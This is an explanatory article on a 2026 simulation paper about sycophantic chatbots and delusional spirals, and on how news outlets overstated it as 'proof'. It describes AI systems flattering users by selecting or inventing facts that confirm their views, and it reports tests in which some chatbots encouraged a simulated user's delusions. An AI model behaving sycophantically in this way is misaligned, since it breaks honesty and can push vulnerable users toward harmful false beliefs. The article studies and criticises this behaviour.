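# How the press reported the 2026 MIT and University of Washington paper on sycophantic chatbots and delusional spirals

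## The paper and what it simulated

Journalists and researchers use the terms "AI psychosis" and "delusional spiraling" for cases in which someone comes out of long conversations with a chatbot firmly convinced of something false. Neither term is a medical diagnosis. A common explanation is that chatbots tend to agree with their users. On 22 February 2026, four researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Washington posted a paper in which they turned this explanation into a small mathematical model and ran it on a computer. News outlets covered the paper in April 2026 and again from August, and some reports called the result a mathematical proof. Judging that coverage requires some knowledge of the model, which takes little more than school arithmetic to follow.

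In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked how constant agreement could convince a person of something false, and whether sound reasoning would protect them. Many of the simulated people became almost certain of something untrue, even though they reasoned perfectly.

The first author, Kartik Chandra, says on his web page that he is a final-year doctoral student at CSAIL, MIT's computer science and artificial intelligence laboratory. Two of his co-authors advise him: Jonathan Ragan-Kelley, also of CSAIL, and Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences. Another co-author, Max Kleiman-Weiner, works at the University of Washington in Seattle. Chandra studies how people work out what others are thinking, and the paper is closer to that research than to tests of commercial AI products.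 It treats a conversation as an exchange between rational parties, an approach that cognitive scientists, economists and political scientists had already applied to echo chambers and polarization. They had found that beliefs can polarize even when nobody is reasoning badly.

Sycophancy, in research on AI, means a chatbot's bias towards agreeing with users and validating what they say. It arises because developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the system according to people's reactions to its replies, and people often react well to replies they find agreeable. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, distinguish this bias from hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to state invented facts. A sycophantic reply can mislead even when it is true, because the user's existing beliefs helped determine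 which reply she got.

An ideal Bayesian is an imaginary reasoner who holds every belief as a probability and updates it using Bayes' rule. When she receives news, she works out how much likelier it would be if a claim were true than if it were false, and adjusts her confidence in the claim accordingly. She is ideal only in that she calculates correctly, so she can still be misled if she mistakes a biased source for a fair one. Chandra and colleagues chose such a reasoner because, they argue, she gives an upper bound on how well humans can resist a sycophantic chatbot, so if she can fall for one, it should be no surprise when ordinary people do.

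The paper is a preprint, which Chandra and his co-authors posted on the research repository arXiv before independent experts had reviewed it for a journal or conference. There is no sign of a reviewed or revised version. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), a July paper on the same subject, still cites it as a preprint, and PPC Land, a trade site for the advertising industry, was still describing the first version in late August. The lack of review matters less than it would for an experiment on people, because Chandra and his co-authors released their source code and anyone can check the main results for the simplest kind of user by hand.

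### One round of the conversation

The simulated user is unsure about a fact with two possible values. In the paper's running example, the question is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the true answer is "safe". The true answer stays the same throughout the simulation. The user and chatbot go through a series of rounds, each with four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. The program draws it at random from her current belief, so a user who is 60% confident that vaccines are dangerous will voice that view in 60% of such rounds. She might write that she is having doubts about the flu shot.
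2. The bot looks at two facts that bear on the question. The paper compares them to the day's headlines: a new study did or did not find a link between vaccines and autism, and a child had either a sore arm or a severe allergic reaction after a flu shot. The bot does not know whether vaccines are safe. It sees only the headlines, which lean towards the truth without settling it.
3. The bot picks a reply. With some probability it replies impartially, which means that it chooses one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully. Otherwise it replies sycophantically and selects whichever statement would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the statement is true.
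4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round starts from the new belief.

Suppose she has voiced her doubts, the study found no link with autism, and the child had a severe allergic reaction. An impartial bot is equally likely to report either fact. A sycophantic bot tells her something alarming, either that the child had the reaction, which is true, or that the study found a link, which is false.

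Chandra and colleagues use π for the model's central parameter, the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. At π = 0 the bot is always impartial, at π = 1 it always picks the validating reply, and at π = 0.5 it does so half the time.

The program doesn't bias the bot toward either answer about vaccines. If the user says the next day that vaccines are probably safe, a sycophantic reply will support that instead. Any lasting conviction develops through the exchange between user and bot.

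The simplest user in the paper is "naive". She reasons perfectly but always assumes that the bot is impartial. When it tells her about an allergic reaction, she thinks this was one of two headlines that came up by chance, and doesn't realize that her own message influenced the choice.

Chandra and his co-authors define a delusional spiral as a rise over the conversation in the user's confidence in the false answer. To have an event that a computer could count, they also define a catastrophic delusional spiral, in which the user reaches at least 99% confidence in the false answer at some point within 100 rounds. The 99% represents a level of certainty at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by canceling a vaccination appointment. A user who reaches that level once counts, even if later replies bring her confidence back below it.

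The user starts undecided, with a belief of 0.5 in each answer. Each fact points towards the true answer with probability 3/5 and the false one with probability 2/5, so a single fact is weak evidence. The researchers varied π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations at each value.

One detail of the vaccine story does not match these settings. In the story, the value 1 stands for an alarming headline, but the simulation makes 1 more likely when vaccines are safe, so alarming news would be evidence of safety. The settings are symmetric between the two answers, so swapping the labels fixes the story without changing any result. The worked example below uses the corrected version, in which alarming news is more likely if vaccines are dangerous.

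### The arithmetic of a spiral

Those settings determine how much each headline changes the naive user's belief. (The figures in this part are calculated from the paper's definitions, except where the text credits them to its authors.) An alarming headline has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. It is 1.5 times as likely if they are dangerous, so by Bayes' rule she multiplies her odds on danger by 1.5 when she sees one. She divides those odds by 1.5 when she sees a reassuring headline.

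She starts at even odds, with a belief of 0.50 that vaccines are dangerous. One alarming reply raises her belief to 0.60, a second to 0.69 and a third to 0.77. Each further reply raises it by less. After eleven, her odds are about 86 to 1, or just under 98.9%. The twelfth raises them to about 130 to 1, past the 99% threshold of 99 to 1. Only the net count matters, so thirty alarming replies and eighteen reassuring ones leave her with the same belief as twelve alarming replies in a row.

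She will rarely reach that point with an impartial bot. Vaccines are safe, so 60% of the replies reassure her and 40% alarm her, and she gets there only if the alarming replies outnumber the reassuring ones by twelve. The chance that this ever happens is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%, and stopping the conversation at 100 rounds lowers it to about 0.7%. Chandra and colleagues likewise describe the rate at π = 0 as very low but not quite zero, since chance alone can produce a long run of misleading news.

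Sycophancy changes the odds of the bets while the game is going on. An impartial reply alarms her 40% of the time whatever she thinks. A sycophantic reply alarms her whenever she has just voiced the alarming view, and she voices it exactly as often as her belief dictates. If b is her current belief in danger, the chance that the next reply alarms her is

πb + 0.4(1 − π).

If π is 0.5, the chance of an alarming reply is 45% at the start, when her belief b is 0.5, so the conversation slightly favors the truth. If the first two replies happen to be alarming, her belief rises to 0.69 and the chance of another alarming reply rises to about 55%. From then on, the conversation moves her away from the truth on average, and each move in that direction makes another more likely.

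The tipping point is a belief of 0.4 + 0.1/π. For π = 0.5 that is 0.60. For π = 0.8 it is 0.525, and a single alarming reply can push an undecided user past it. If π is below one sixth, the formula gives a value above 1, so there is no tipping point. The truth then keeps an advantage whatever the user believes, but a smaller one, so more users reach the line by chance.

Chandra and colleagues ran the program and counted the results rather than working out such thresholds. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a mathematical follow-up posted in June, offers equations in which a user's opinion can settle into either of two stable states, one of them delusional, once the feedback passes a critical strength. It criticizes Chandra and colleagues for not working out thresholds and instead explaining the move from one state to the other with heuristic arguments and case studies.

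### Results for the naive user

In the simulations, the naive user suffered catastrophic spirals significantly more often than with an impartial bot at every tested value of π from 0.1 up. The rate climbed with π and reached 0.5 at π = 1. Chandra and colleagues graph the rates in between without listing them, but the definitions are simple enough for a reader to calculate close approximations.

| Sycophancy rate π | Belief above which replies favor the falsehood | Catastrophic spirals, sycophantic bot | Catastrophic spirals, randomly fabricating bot |
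|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | none | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 31% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 44% | 14% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 23% |

The 50% in the bottom row follows from the user's starting belief of 0.5 and from rules that treat both answers alike. It does not mean that a fully sycophantic chatbot deludes half of the people who use it, or that the researchers discovered a natural ceiling of one half. At π = 1 the bot never reports impartially, so its replies contain no information about whether vaccines are safe. The user is therefore equally likely to become certain that they are dangerous or certain that they are safe. Nearly every conversation reaches one of these extremes well before round 100 (after about 17 rounds on average), so half end at each. Which one she reaches depends largely on what she happened to say first.

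The other half of those users become certain of the truth, with no better reason for their certainty than the deluded half. The researchers plotted ten sample conversations for π = 0.8, which show the same split, with some users moving quickly to the correct belief and others to the false one. In this model, a sycophantic bot strengthens whichever belief the user already leans toward. Batista and Griffiths derived a closely related result with a somewhat different model, in which the bot generates examples that fit the user's current guess. On average, users get no closer to the truth, but each grows more confident in her initial guess.

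Chandra and colleagues built a second bot to address the possible objection that the sycophantic bot misleads people mainly because it can make things up, not because it is sycophantic. The second bot departs from impartial reporting just as often, with probability π, but when it does, it makes a claim at random, regardless of what the user has said.

Random fabrication also caused catastrophic spirals, but significantly fewer than sycophantic fabrication at every value of π above zero. This is because the random bot's chance of giving an alarming reply is 0.4 + 0.1π, which, unlike the sycophant's, does not depend on the user's belief b. Invented claims weaken the evidence and make unlucky runs more common, but a user who drifts towards the falsehood does not make further alarming replies more likely. Even at π = 1, where every reply is in effect a coin toss, only about 23% of users would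 reach the 99% threshold within 100 rounds, compared with 50% with the sycophant.

The paper's title uses the word "cause" on the basis of these two comparisons. Raising π with everything else held fixed produced more catastrophic spirals, and cutting the link between the user's message and the bot's reply produced fewer. This is a sound way to establish a cause inside a simulation, because the researchers control every other quantity. They then tested a bot that could state only true facts and a user who knew that the bot might be biased. Each change lowered the rates but did not remove the effect.

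### How far the model reaches

The exact percentages depend on settings that Chandra and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily, though with plausibility in mind. They report that a user who starts closer to the truth, or a stricter threshold of certainty, lowers the rates in every condition but doesn't change the pattern between them. The arithmetic supports this, since a user who begins 80% sure that vaccines are safe needs fifteen net alarming replies to reach the threshold instead of twelve, which makes delusion less likely, but a higher π still raises the chance of it.

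Only one of the simulation's settings, π, is tied to a real-world measurement. It is how often a chatbot picks, out of everything it could mention, the one item that best supports the user's current opinion. The paper gives an order-of-magnitude estimate of 50% to 70% for leading chatbots, citing 2025 tests by Fanous and colleagues of how chatbots respond to users' objections. For the naive user, that range would mean catastrophic spirals in roughly 31% to 40% of conversations. According to Batista and Griffiths, those tests found sycophantic behavior in 58.2% of cases across medical and mathematical queries, but the chatbots switched from a correct to an incorrect answer in only 14.7%. The second figure is arguably closer to what the simulated bot does when it invents evidence to please the user, and with π at about 0.15 the rate of catastrophic spirals would be a few percent. Neither figure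 measures quite what π stands for, so it would be a mistake to apply the simulated rates to actual chatbot users.

In the simulation, the "user" is a probability that a program updates, and the "bot" is a rule for choosing between a handful of possible statements. No human subjects or language models took part, so the results give no grounds for ranking companies' chatbots. The simulated conversation concerns one yes-or-no question, whereas the people whose stories open the paper came to believe in elaborate discoveries and revelations. Chandra and colleagues call their question narrow. They point out that their model covers only the formation of beliefs, while "AI psychosis" often involves other symptoms, such as spending excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawing from friends.

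Some of the model's simplifications make the user more vulnerable than a real person might be. She has no source of information besides the bot and never ends the conversation early. Because the model supplies new facts in every round, she also counts each reply as new evidence of equal weight, whereas a real person may discount encouragement they have already heard many times. Other simplifications make her less vulnerable. The simulated bot cannot flatter, argue at length or become a companion, and the user has no wish to be right. The claim that people can be no more robust than an ideal reasoner is therefore fair as a description of how they process the replies they get, but much weaker as a description of how they fare in real life, where they can end the conversation and talk to a friend.

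Batista and Griffiths, both at Princeton, tested the mechanism on people in an experiment the same month. They asked 557 participants to discover the rule behind the number sequence 2-4-6 while OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat supplied further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. When the chatbot took its examples from a fixed list, regardless of what participants guessed, 29.5% found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with the ordinary chatbot, close to the 8.4% among participants whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence in their wrong answers. This is good evidence that belief-confirming replies can mislead people in roughly the way the models predict. Overconfidence about a number puzzle is far from a delusion, though, and the median participant spent 5.4 minutes on the task.

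*The Dynamics of Delusion*, an April 2026 study, fitted a statistical model to real chat logs from people who had developed delusions. The chatbots endorsed delusional ideas in 28.6% of their messages and the people in 15.3% of theirs. A model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the human. This is consistent with the kind of feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated. But the sample consists of conversations in which delusions occurred, so it cannot show how common delusions are among chatbot users in general.

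Other researchers citing the February paper have mostly specified that its result comes from a model. *CoMPASS* (2026), a November study of how chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, credits Chandra and his co-authors with showing "in a Bayesian model" that sustained sycophancy can drive even an ideally rational user into a delusional spiral.

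## How a simulation came to be called a mathematical proof

The paper drew little notice for about five weeks after its posting on 22 February. Meanwhile, sycophancy was in the news because of other research. On 20 March the technology site Futurism published Dupré's (2026) *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, which covered an analysis of real chat logs. On 26 March the journal Science published a Stanford study of 11 AI systems. Three days later Fortune (2026) reported that all 11 were sycophantic to some degree, and that people had already linked the same flaw to cases of delusional and suicidal behavior.

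By the start of April, many readers had heard that chatbots flatter people and that some users had lost touch with reality. A paper from MIT that seemed to link the two mathematically had obvious appeal.

### The thread, an objection and a remark by Elon Musk

A user named Nav Toor posted a widely shared thread about the paper on X no later than the early hours of 1 April. According to a second-hand account in Blockchain.News' *AI Chatbots and Delusional Spirals* (2026), Toor presented the paper as a mathematical proof that ChatGPT induces delusional spiraling. He added that the industry's two fixes, truthful bots and warnings to users, both fail because of how companies train chatbots. He also mentioned a man who had talked to a chatbot for 300 hours and a psychiatrist who had hospitalized 12 patients.

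Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, shared the thread to object to it. As Blockchain.News reported his side of the argument, the paper is a stylized model, one that strips a situation down to a few features so that researchers can study one mechanism in isolation, and it does not prove design intent. The Blockchain.News account looks machine-written, quotes neither man at length and blurs which criticisms are Mollick's own, so it is decent evidence of what the two were arguing about but not of their wording.

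If the account is accurate, Toor misreads the paper on training. Chandra and colleagues mention training only to explain where sycophancy comes from. The simulation involves no training, so training cannot be why the fixes fall short there. Both fixes did lower the rate of spirals.

Within a day or so, two of the pieces discussed below also mentioned the man and his 300 hours. The paper does mention the man, Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a mathematical discovery, but it gives no number of hours, so the writers had another source. It may well have been the thread, though newspapers had told Brooks's story in 2025 and the writers may have remembered it from there.

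Press coverage first mentioned Elon Musk on 7 April, when the Indian news site Asianet Newsable wrote that tech leaders including Musk had called "this" a "major problem". The article names no other leader and does not identify the post Musk was answering. It covers both the paper and the Stanford study, and the sentence about Musk follows several paragraphs on the Stanford study, so "this" could refer to either study or to sycophancy in general. The words "major problem" are not enough to show that Musk endorsed the paper, let alone the claim that it proves something.

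Musk is not a neutral judge either, because his company makes Grok, which competes with ChatGPT. In *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis*, Landymore calls him a longtime rival of Altman, the head of OpenAI, and describes an earlier exchange in which Musk responded with a grave warning to a post linking ChatGPT to at least nine deaths.

### From "show" to "prove"

In their abstract, Chandra and colleagues write that they "show that in this model" an idealized user is vulnerable. They never write that they have proved anything. After comparing the sycophantic bot with one that fabricates at random, they take the results "to suggest" that sycophancy is a cause.

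On 2 April the news-digest app Inshorts published an item headlined *MIT researchers prove AI chatbots like ChatGPT can send users into a "delusional spiral"*, though the first of its two sentences used the milder "found". Ruben Dominguez, who writes the newsletter The AI Corner, went much further the same day. Dominguez (2026), in *MIT Proved ChatGPT Is Designed to Make You Delusional*, called the paper a "formal proof" and said that the perfectly rational person ended up delusional "every time the model ran".

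That last claim is false. Even when every reply is sycophantic, only half of the simulated naive users end up deluded. But the claim is a fairly natural inference from the word "proof". People expect a proven result to hold without exceptions, and a rate of 3%, 31% or 50% fits that expectation poorly.

*The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University blog post, contains much the same mistake. It describes the paper as a formal mathematical proof that the spiral is "structurally guaranteed", however skeptical the user is at the start. But a user who starts closer to the truth spirals less often. The blog's author seems to have pictured a bot that nudges the user towards the false idea with every reply, whereas the simulated bot supports whichever view the user has just voiced.

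The researchers are partly responsible for this. Their title includes the word "Cause" and doesn't mention a model. They also use "formal" several times to describe a model whose parts are exactly defined, and a hurried reader could easily mistake "formal model" for "formal proof".

### Whether "proof" is the right word

A mathematical proof deduces a theorem from stated assumptions. Chandra and colleagues stated assumptions but no theorem. They estimated their rates by counting simulated conversations, and tested whether the differences between them were larger than chance would produce.

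With 10,000 runs at each setting, an estimate will usually be within one percentage point of a true rate of 50%, and within about 0.2 points of a true rate of 0.7%. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 0.7% with an impartial bot and 3% with a slightly sycophantic one. But the runs measure how a program behaves at eleven values of π, with one main choice for the strength of the evidence. A theorem would cover a whole range of values and show where the effect begins and ends.

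Such a theorem would be fairly easy to write for the naive user, since the short calculations in the previous section already cover her chances with an impartial bot and with a fully sycophantic one. The informed user's chances are much harder to work out by hand, because she estimates both how sycophantic the bot is and whether the claim is true, and every reply changes both estimates. For her, the researchers rely on simulations and significance tests. When the bot could invent facts, they found a rate significantly above the impartial baseline only for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5. The word "proof" therefore fits best for the naive user, where the result is least surprising. The researchers more or less concede that one would expect a bot that makes things up to be able to mislead someone who trusts it completely.

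Still, the word "proof" is defensible. Many people assume that good reasoning always protects a person from this kind of delusion. A single counterexample is enough to refute that claim, without any survey or experiment, and the model supplies one in a perfect reasoner who ends up deluded.

The counterexample this defense relies on is too easy to produce, because a perfect reasoner can also, through bad luck, end up deluded by an impartial bot. The paper adds the finding that sycophancy raises the rate of delusion, and within the model that finding is about as secure as any computed result can be.

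The headlines left out the qualification "within the model". A mathematical result shows what follows if its assumptions hold. Computation inside the model cannot establish whether people weigh evidence as the simulated user does, or whether ChatGPT chooses its replies as the simulated bot does. "Prove" is defensible with the qualification, but it is misleading to write simply that MIT has proved something about ChatGPT, because readers will reasonably suppose that the researchers have settled those questions too.

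Some outlets used better wording. PPC Land later called the work a "formal simulation", which conveys its exactness without implying certainty. On 2 April itself, Shahid (2026) wrote in *New MIT Study Warns AI Chatbots Can Make Users Delusional*, on the cryptocurrency site BeInCrypto, that the study "did not test real users" and that the researchers had built a simulation instead.

### From "a bot" to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok

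The body of the paper does not mention ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, and ChatGPT's name occurs only in the reference list, in the titles and addresses of news articles. Inshorts nonetheless attributed a finding about all three products to the study. Freiberger, in the headline *Stanford Just Proved That ChatGPT Makes You Trust False Beliefs*, claimed a proof, named a product that the researchers had not tested and credited the wrong university. Dominguez credited MIT and Berkeley, then listed the correct institutions further down. Blaze Media quoted the abstract accurately but described the paper's imaginary user, an ideal reasoner, as a "human interlocutor".

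It was a mistake to report the simulation as a result about ChatGPT, because nobody had run ChatGPT for the study. The mistake is understandable, since Chandra and colleagues plainly mean their work to apply to real products. They open with real people whom chatbots had led astray, write that sycophancy emerges in "today's chatbots", and cite measurements of leading models for their estimate of π. Journalists can reasonably give ChatGPT as an example of a chatbot, as Shahid did.

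Later in April, another team did test real chatbots. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that researchers at City University of New York and King's College London invented a user with symptoms of psychosis and sent this user's messages to the chatbots. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and the newer ChatGPT model held back. The writers of 2 April could not have known that the products would behave differently in this test, but listing brand names under a result that concerns none of them implies that they all behave alike.

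The substitution also appears in a reference database. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and lesser categories such as hazards. An AI system wrote the monitor's entry of 5 April, *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026). The entry names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, lists delusional spiraling as a psychological harm that their use "has directly led" to, and classifies the matter as an incident on the basis of "empirical studies".

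The study in Science was empirical but measured how people handle personal conflicts. Delusional spiraling came from the other study, where the term means that a number in a computer program has gone up. The incident label may well be right, given the real cases that journalists have documented, but the OECD entry cites the wrong evidence for it. The OECD does note that such entries do not represent its official views.

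### From a by-product to a purpose

The most serious change concerns intent. Chandra and colleagues write that sycophancy "naturally emerges" from training on user feedback, and they stress that their simulated bot has no goal of convincing the user of anything. The words "designed to" occur once in the paper, in a quotation from Senator Amy Klobuchar, who told a congressional hearing in October 2025 that chatbots "are frequently designed to tell users what they want to hear". Even she was talking about pleasing users, which she said could lead to the rabbit hole.

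Dominguez's headline turned this into a chatbot "Designed to Make You Delusional", but his article does not support the phrase. A few paragraphs down, he attributes the chatbot's agreement to users' ratings, as does the paper, which treats that agreement as an unintended by-product. He also claims in the headline that nothing now being done will work, and he ends the free part of the article by offering paying subscribers nine "anti-sycophancy prompts".

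Mollick's objection is decisive on this point because the researchers set the sycophancy rate, π, themselves. The simulation can show what sycophancy does to a simulated user, but not why any company's chatbot is sycophantic, because the program doesn't model the reason.

HRExaminer's *Mirror, Mirror, On the Wall* makes a weaker claim that deserves to be taken more seriously, calling sycophancy "a Design Problem, Not a Bug". Developers choose what to reward in training, they know that users reward agreement, and they could choose differently. The paper also urges them to tackle sycophancy directly. A company can be responsible for this design problem without wanting its customers to become deluded.

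The newsletter Ninzaverse said the study "mathematically proves" that conversational AI can encourage even logical people to become delusional, but a few lines earlier it had told readers that no one designed ChatGPT to make users delusional.

### The Media Lab's experience in 2025

Another MIT group had trouble with press wording the summer before. In June 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab released *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also before peer review. According to the MIT Media Lab, they fitted 54 people with sensors that record brain activity and asked them to write essays. Some headlines were restrained, such as TechNewsWorld's *MIT Study Finds ChatGPT Can Harm Critical Thinking Over Time* (2025). But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that headlines about AI making us "stupid and lazy" had gone viral. Kosmyna and her colleagues published a request that journalists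 avoid terms such as "stupid" and "dumb". The lab's list of coverage nevertheless includes a headline about why ChatGPT is "dangerous for your brain".

Those journalists at least started with a finding about people, which they stretched from 54 essay writers to everybody. The headline writers of April 2026 were covering a study with no human subjects. Their word, "prove", was also harder to catch than "stupid", which might make an editor hesitate. "Prove" sounds like a compliment to the researchers, and it looks wrong only to a reader who knows what kind of work they did.

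## What the news reports of April 2026 said

The articles differed in how much they explained about the research. BeInCrypto reported that it involved no real people, while Blaze Media's readers would probably have concluded that it did.

ProPakistani's *Researchers Warn AI Chatbots May Encourage 'Delusional Spiraling'* (2026) came out on 1 April. Shahid's article for BeInCrypto followed on the evening of 2 April, and Gujarat Samachar's *Overreliance on AI chatbots may weaken critical thinking, warn MIT researchers* (2026) had appeared by 4 April. The Decoder, a news site about AI, ran a much fuller account, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. It cites the Stanford study in Science, so it was published no earlier than 26 March. The exact publication dates of IBTimes UK's *Can AI Chatbots Make You Delusional?* and Blaze Media's *A new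 study reveals why chatbots can drive even smart, sane people crazy* (2026) are uncertain.

### How they described the method

Shahid's report was under 250 words long. He wrote that the researchers had simulated a person chatting with a chatbot over time and modeled how the person's beliefs changed after each response. He changed the paper's vaccine example to "a health concern", about which the user receives selected facts that support a suspicion. All of this matches the paper. His one mistake was writing that belief "strengthens with each interaction". In the simulation, the user's confidence falls as well as rises, and when half of the bot's replies are sycophantic, about two thirds of naive users never become certain of the falsehood.

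The Decoder described a round of the conversation, from the user's opinion through the bot's reply to the user's updated belief. It explained the sycophancy rate and reported 10,000 simulated conversations for each value of that rate. A careful reader could have rebuilt much of the model from the article.

IBTimes UK wrote that the researchers "created a model of a very logical person using an AI chatbot". This is correct but leaves out that the chatbot was also a model, so readers could easily picture a program exchanging messages with the real ChatGPT. The team from City University of New York and King's College London ran an experiment of that kind, but Chandra and his co-authors did not.

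Asia Business Daily, a Korean newspaper, came closer to describing the simulated users as people. In its article *AI Flattery Can Lead Even Rational Individuals Into Delusions*, agents capable of rational judgment "participate as test subjects" and adjust their confidence "while conversing with AI". In this kind of research, an agent is anything that holds beliefs or makes choices, including a few lines of code, but few newspaper readers would know that. The article also said that the researchers varied the degree of sycophancy from 0 to 1, which is more detail than most outlets gave.

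The Blaze Media article, by the novelist Andrew Edwards, went furthest in making the study sound like an experiment on people. He described two "approaches", one of "testing with" an ideally rational person and another of warning the human user that the chatbot was sycophantic, and reported that "both tests produced unfortunate outcomes". He never mentioned a simulation, so anyone who knows psychology experiments would imagine volunteers in front of screens, some of whom had been warned. However, he wrote that sycophancy causes the problem "at least in part", which is more careful than several of the headlines.

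ProPakistani defined delusional spiraling as a situation in which a chatbot repeatedly agrees with a user and so gradually strengthens beliefs that may be inaccurate. This definition includes the cause that the researchers were investigating. Chandra and colleagues defined a spiral only by what happens to the user's belief, so they could ask whether agreement makes spirals more common. They found that even an impartial bot occasionally produces one. ProPakistani's definition rules out spirals without sycophancy, which would have left no causal question to study.

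Several outlets also wrongly suggested that the simulated user's reasoning deteriorates. IBTimes UK wrote that a flattering chatbot can mislead someone who "starts off thinking logically and reasonably". The Decoder's headline had chatbots "break" rational thinkers, and Gujarat Samachar presented the paper, together with another one, as a warning that reliance on AI may weaken critical thinking. In the simulation, the user applies Bayes' rule as exactly in the hundredth round as in the first, and she ends up wrong because of the replies she gets and what she assumes about their source. Chandra and his co-authors chose a perfect reasoner to rule out bad thinking as the explanation, and they recommend that policymakers stop treating delusional spirals as a sign of lazy or irrational users. Reports that warn of declining critical thinking put the blame back on the user's reasoning.

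IBTimes UK also wrongly reported that the more the chatbot echoes what the user wants to hear, the further the user's belief drifts from the facts. That is true only for users who already lean toward the falsehood, because the simulated chatbot supports true opinions just as much.

### What the reporters relied on

The table compares four of these articles with the two-sentence item from Inshorts. A "figure" here means a result of the simulation, so the 300 hours one man spent with ChatGPT do not count.

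| Report | Simulation stated | Preprint stated | University of Washington credited | Figure given | Limit of the study given | Author or outside expert interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shahid | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, no real users | No |
| IBTimes UK | In part, as "a model" | No | No | No | No | No |
| Blaze Media | No | No | No | No | No | No |
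| Inshorts | No | No | No | No | No | No |

None of the five reports includes an interview about the paper. Edwards quotes Michael Halassa, a professor of neuroscience, on people who spend hours, often late into the night, with a system that never challenges them, but the quotation comes from Halassa's Substack newsletter of the year before and so cannot be about this study. The Decoder quotes Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people, and cites the paper as its source.

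IBTimes UK named no author, university or title, which makes the study hard to look up. Nearly everything it reported about the research is also in the paper's abstract, including the "causal role" of sycophancy, the two attempted remedies and the closing message to developers and policymakers. The one clear addition is an explanation of how true facts can mislead, so the writer may not have read much beyond the abstract. The abstract is accurate, but it is a poor basis for a news story because it contains no numbers and no explanation of what the simulated user believes about the chatbot.

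Inshorts had room for two sentences and used the second for the man with the 300 hours, introducing him with the words "In one case". Because the first sentence is about what the study "found", the second reads as though the researchers had observed him, but the paper took his story from newspaper reports.

Leaving out the University of Washington is a smaller matter, because the shorthand "MIT study" does not mislead anyone about the result, but it is a little unfair to one of the authors. Shahid credited only MIT's CSAIL, and Edwards credited only MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, where one of the four authors works. Both left out Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington. The paper cites his earlier work for two of its central ideas: the feedback loop that can amplify a suspicion, and the method for modeling people who reason about one another's reasoning.

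None of the five reports mentioned that the paper was a preprint. That omission matters less than the lack of interviews, because the paper describes a simulation whose code is public. A reporter who had called one of the paper's authors, or any researcher familiar with such models, could have asked what the simulated user thinks the chatbot is doing, and the answer would have changed the story.

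### The Decoder's figures and its caveat

The Decoder reported that catastrophic spirals were already "significantly more common" at a sycophancy rate of 10% than with an impartial bot, and that at a rate of 100%, half of all simulated users became more than 99% confident in a false belief.

Both statements match the paper, but they are easy to misread. "Significantly" here means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large. For the naive user, the rate rises from about 0.7% to about 3%, so roughly 97 in 100 still avoid a catastrophic spiral. The 50% figure assumes a bot that never gives an impartial reply and a user who starts exactly undecided. The Decoder didn't explain why the figure is 50%, or that it would fall if users began closer to the truth, so a reader could mistake it for a measured level of danger.

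The two figures also come from near the bottom and the very top of the scale. The middle of the curve is more useful for judging what the simulation might imply for existing products, because the paper's rough estimate for leading chatbots is 50% to 70%. Leaving out the middle is understandable, since the paper shows it only in a graph but states the result for 100% in the text.

In its last paragraph, The Decoder called the study's distance from real-world conditions its "biggest caveat". It pointed out that the model reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question and people to an idealized agent, that real users probably behave very differently, and that nobody knows how often delusional spirals occur with today's chatbots. It concluded that the paper makes a plausible case for a possible mechanism. This is the best summary of the paper's standing in any of the April reports, and it is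 a much weaker claim than the headline's "formally prove".

The caveat also conflicts with The Decoder's earlier statement that if a perfect reasoner can fall into a delusional spiral, real people "should be expected to fare worse". This statement has a basis in the paper, which treats the ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how robust humans can be. But if real users behave very differently from the simulated one, some of the differences could protect them.

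### Blaze Media on truth and worldview

Edwards presented the paper as one more episode in the engineers' struggle over what he calls the "balance of truth". He argued that a chatbot that gives people too much truth sends them off to research red heifers, Jekyll Island and the moon landing, while one that gives too little restricts curiosity and innovation. Its makers therefore have to decide how much to let through, and in his account accuracy is not their only concern. They also worry about lawsuits, want to control outcomes, and prefer outcomes that suit their own worldview. Edwards describes that worldview as largely secular, aimed at a global and "post-traditional" economy, and friendly to a hollow kind of New Age spirituality. He also says they tell everyone else that only they are qualified to be in charge.

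Part of Edwards's argument is worth taking seriously, because a small number of companies do decide how chatbots select what to tell a very large number of people. This matters more given the paper's simulation, in which a bot can mislead someone just by choosing which true statements to present. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to ask who controls that selection and what they want, even if they don't share Edwards's religious and political concerns.

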